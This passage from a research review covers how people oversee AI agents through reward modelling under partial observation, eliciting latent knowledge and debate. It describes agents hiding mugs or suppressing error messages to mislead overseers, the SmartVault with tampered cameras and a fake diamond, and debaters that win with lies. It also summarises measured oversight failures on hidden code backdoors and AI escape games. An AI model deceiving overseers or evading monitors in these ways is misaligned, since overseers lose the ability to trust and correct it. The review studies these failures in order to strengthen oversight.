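- In deceptive inflation, the learned policy makes the person overestimate its value by more, on average, and looks better to them. When the trusting person watches the robot hide the mugs, the overestimate rises from 0 to 3 and the estimated value from 2 to 3.
- In overjustification, the learned policy makes the person underestimate its value by less, but its true value is lower. When the robot moves the crate for the suspicious person, the underestimate falls from 1.6 to 0 and the true value from 2 to 1.

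Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Overjustification can also look like good behaviour, since the person ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Their main theorem shows that a policy that looks best to the person but is not truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly best policy that does not look best. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same footage, that the learner has unlimited comparisons, and that people choose between attempts according to their estimates, with some randomness.

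A partial view does not harm training if the policy that looks best is also the best. A person who knew the agent's exact policy, understood the environment and reasoned perfectly would also make estimates that are right on average, but would have little need for the footage.

In the paper's examples, an agent installs software while a person reads the log. The agent learns to suppress error messages if the person is too trusting, and to fill the log with details they would rather not read if they are too suspicious. In both cases, the log depends only on what happened on the computer. Real computer-use agents also write a final answer, which gives them another way to mislead an overseer.

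### Correcting for the missing view

A learner that knew what the person could see, and what they would conclude from it, could interpret their choices more carefully. If a trusting person prefers an empty table, for example, the learner could work out that they want the mugs in the crate and wrongly believe them to be there. Lang and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons, such a learner can narrow the true value function down to

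G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant that makes no difference to the best policy. G′ can be any function that some reward could produce in this environment and that averages to zero under every belief the person might form. They call the set of these functions the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the person's choices reveal everything the learner needs. Otherwise, no algorithm can find the true values from the choices alone.

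Both cases occur in the software examples. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the person's choices show only an average of the two values. A value function that gives a very high score to suppressing errors could fit those choices perfectly. The example with the overlong log does not have this ambiguity.

Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four small tests with a simulated person. Ordinary training led to the wrong policy every time, while the corrected version found the right one in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain.

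Where there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the person's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values. Learning those beliefs in the first place is harder, because they differ from person to person and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complicated scene. The researchers suggest modelling only what people expect about the features that matter to them.

They also mention combining many quick judgements from partial views with a few more laborious ones from full views. Suppose someone walks over to the table after one attempt in 20, chosen at random, and records the true value. With the trusting person, hiding the mugs would still earn an average of 2.85 points, compared with 2 for putting two in the crate. To make hiding the worse choice, inspections would have to cover more than a third of attempts. With one inspection in 20, the person would instead have to deduct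 more than 17 points each time they found hidden mugs. Rare inspections can therefore work, but only if the penalties are much larger than the value of the task.

### The diamond in the vault

In the mug example, someone could at least walk to the table. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) used a thought experiment called the SmartVault to consider what to do when every sensor might be misleading.

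*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras by operating traps and other controls that can stop a robber. The system uses a model to predict what the cameras will show, and searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions protect the diamond, but others let it disappear while someone tampers with the cameras so that it still seems to be there. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* adds that someone might replace the diamond with a fake.

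Watching the footage more carefully won't help if it is identical in all these cases. But to predict what a camera would show, the model may have had to infer that someone would tamper with it. That information could then exist inside the model even though it never appears on the screen. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the model to report it.

One obvious approach is to train the model to answer questions like "is the diamond still in the vault?", using examples that people can label. In those examples, the true answer matches the one a person would give after watching the footage. A model that only learned to predict people's answers would therefore do as well in training as an honest one, but it would say the diamond was safe whenever the cameras showed it. Christiano and colleagues conclude that a simple training strategy is not enough, and they look for counterexamples to more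 elaborate ones.

A secret scale under the diamond might expose the theft, as long as nobody had tampered with it and the overseer used it only for checking. If its readings became part of the training reward, the system could learn to keep the right weight on the scale.

The thought experiment is mainly about an overseer who can't see what happened, but Ajeya Cotra also discussed one who can't understand it, in a comment on ARC's announcement of the report. For example, a robber might use technology that no human could follow. She expected a solution to cover this case as long as people could understand the outcome, that the diamond is gone. An overseer who also can't judge the outcome needs a different kind of help.

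### A debate over a few pixels

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each answers a question, and then they take turns making short statements. The judge decides which one said the most true and useful things, and training rewards the winner. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

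They tested a simple version with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits:

1. They trained a small neural network to recognise a digit from a few bright pixels chosen at random. This network was the judge.
2. Two debaters saw the whole image. One had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one.
3. The debaters took turns revealing one bright pixel each, up to a total of four or six.
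4. The judge saw only these pixels and chose between the two claimed digits.

In a version that was harder for the honest debater, the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater wins, lie named in advance | Honest debater wins, lie not named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
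| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

With random pixels, the judge chose among ten digits, while in the main debate it chose between two. The two-way choice was harder than it sounds, because the liar could try all nine wrong digits for each image, and the honest debater lost if any of them worked. A judge that guessed would choose correctly all nine times for only about one image in 500.

In many of the successful lies, the dishonest debater presented a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels. If they could also have revealed dark ones, an honest debater could have shown a dark pixel where an 8 would have been bright.

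They also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could describe the image in words and draw rectangles, and each could reveal one pixel. An honest debater might say that the middle of a small rectangle was the cat's green eye. If the liar replied that it was a blade of grass, the honest debater could point out that grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green. They found it extremely difficult to lie successfully, but they only played the game informally.

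The digit experiment provides little evidence about overseers who lack understanding, because the judge lacked pixels rather than skill. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that they replaced "thinks better" with "knows more". The revealed pixels were also always genuine. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin is never revealed. Debate could direct an overseer to the one important screenshot among 300, but it could not settle whether the mugs were in the crate if no camera had recorded them.

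A debate over a few pixels also leaves no room for a long argument. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater makes a long, complicated case that the honest debater cannot rebut briefly. Human judges may also reject a true argument because they already believe the opposite.

### Debates with real images and harder tasks

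In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) tested debate on ordinary questions about images. Pairs of small vision-language models debated before a judge, a language model that could not see the image. The models debated only the questions on which they disagreed, each defending its own answer. The judge read their descriptions of the image and two rounds of argument. For comparison, the researchers ran "consultancy", in which the judge questioned a single model.

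| Model | Accuracy alone | Judge's accuracy after consultancy | Judge's accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

These figures cover only the questions on which the models disagreed. Debate helped the weakest model most, while for the strongest it was only 0.6 percentage points better than consultancy. In consultancy, three of the four models persuaded the judge much more often than they were right.

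The judge had 32 billion parameters and was trained to reason, while the debaters had about 7 billion each. The judge was therefore weaker mainly because it could not see the image, so this experiment also largely tested an overseer that sees too little. Unlike the pixels in the digit experiment, the descriptions could be false. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model that invents visual details can mislead the judge, and they suggest showing the judge part of the image.

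A judge that receives the image may still not use it. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) cites a test in which supplying the image raised judges' accuracy by less than 5%. A common check is to edit the image and see whether the judge's verdict changes. If it doesn't, the judge may not have used the image, or it may have been unable to make out the edited detail. To distinguish these, a developer can keep the image unchanged, add a false statement about it to the answer, and check whether the judge detects the error. Better instructions might help a judge that doesn't use the image, but one that can't make out the detail needs a sharper image or a better visual encoder.

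Tests in which the judge has all the evidence are more informative about overseers who lack skill. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about patterns in grids. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In one pairing, the stronger model could solve 62.5% of the puzzles by itself and the judge only 12.5%.

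The judge scored higher with debate than with consultancy in three of five pairings, by about 14 to 16 percentage points with the main prompts, and debate made no clear difference in the other two. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions than with consultancy and rejected about as many correct ones. This is encouraging for training, where such false positives do the most damage.

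Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that distinguished the successful pairings. The critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, so a single critique would be about as useful and take less computation. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the researchers don't know whether the result extends to tasks that a program can't check.

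People may benefit from debate too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements about unfamiliar scientific and technical topics for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange of written arguments, and chose again. After a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After consultancy, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

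That is a real improvement, but guessing would have given 50%. Weighted voting among several people worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though the fall may have been due to chance. Carro and colleagues used no images, so their results can't show whether debate would help someone check a screen recording.

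### How oversight fails as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chance of success depends on the difference in ability. They had language models play four games between a "Guard", which represents the overseer, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat it. They rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. If E_G and E_H are the scores of the Guard and the Houdini in a particular game, the Guard's chance of winning is

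p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

The Guard wins half the time when the two players' scores are equal, and about 9% of the time when the Houdini is 400 points ahead. These scores measure skill at one game, while a separate score measures general ability. The researchers then estimated how quickly skill at each game rises with general ability.

They also studied oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages with an 80% chance each would have about a 51% chance overall. The table shows the estimated chance of success with the best number of stages when the final system is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability.

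| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a deliberately hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The chances fall further as the gap grows. Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge choosing between two sides would be right half the time by guessing. Encouragingly, more capable judges did better in the main debate test, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.

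In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker much more than it helped the overseer. More capable attackers were more likely to produce a working fault, but their working faults were no harder to find.

None of the four games is visual. An agent that acts on a screen could also exploit what the overseer can't see, which might make its success rise faster with ability. But even a weak overseer may easily recognise a wrong hotel booking in a screenshot. The percentages are therefore poor predictions for visual agents, but they are a reason to test an overseer against agents of increasing ability instead of assuming that one good result will last.

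### Does supervising the steps help?

Reviewing each step can give an overseer more views. If the camera showed the robot pushing the mugs along the table instead of lifting them, even a trusting person might become suspicious. But the robot could learn to lift the mugs out of view and set them down beside the crate. In the model by Lang and colleagues, the person already receives an observation at every moment, and the theorem still applies. Judging the same footage more often does not reveal the hidden end of the table. Approval in foresight can still reduce the incentive to hide things over several steps, as it did in the MONA experiment with the blocked camera.

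Steps are more useful to an overseer who lacks skill, because they can break a hard question into smaller ones. Irving and colleagues describe how two debaters could settle a dispute about the result of a long simulation. One debater states what the simulation looked like halfway through, the other says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step. The judge would then need to check only that step. For a simulation with 300 steps, this would take at most nine rounds.

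This works if the judge can recognise a mistake in a single step, both debaters can describe the situation at any point, and the simulation has no chance events. A computer task may not meet these conditions, and some mistakes only become visible across several steps. For example, an agent might mention a patient's name in one message and a diagnosis in another. Each message could look harmless on its own, but together they reveal the patient's diagnosis.

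For agents that act, Irving and colleagues propose holding a separate debate for each action during training. A person could not judge hundreds of debates for every attempt, so they suggest training a model to predict the person's decisions. The agents would then learn to satisfy this model and might exploit its errors.

People can miss an agent's mistakes even when they are shown its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of a computer-use agent. With an existing display of the agent's steps and summaries, they missed small errors with important effects. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final accuracy did not improve meaningfully. An overseer using such a display might therefore stop checking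 too soon.

Help from an AI judge could have the same effect, and planting errors is a good way to test for it. *EduPanel* (2026) had twelve experts rate twelve teaching videos without help, then showed them an AI judge's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the scores by at least two points to measure whether the experts noticed. The annotators who saw the Universal Verifier's verdicts were not tested this way. For a computer-use agent, a developer could plant a false claim about a screenshot and record whether the overseer opens the screenshot to check it.
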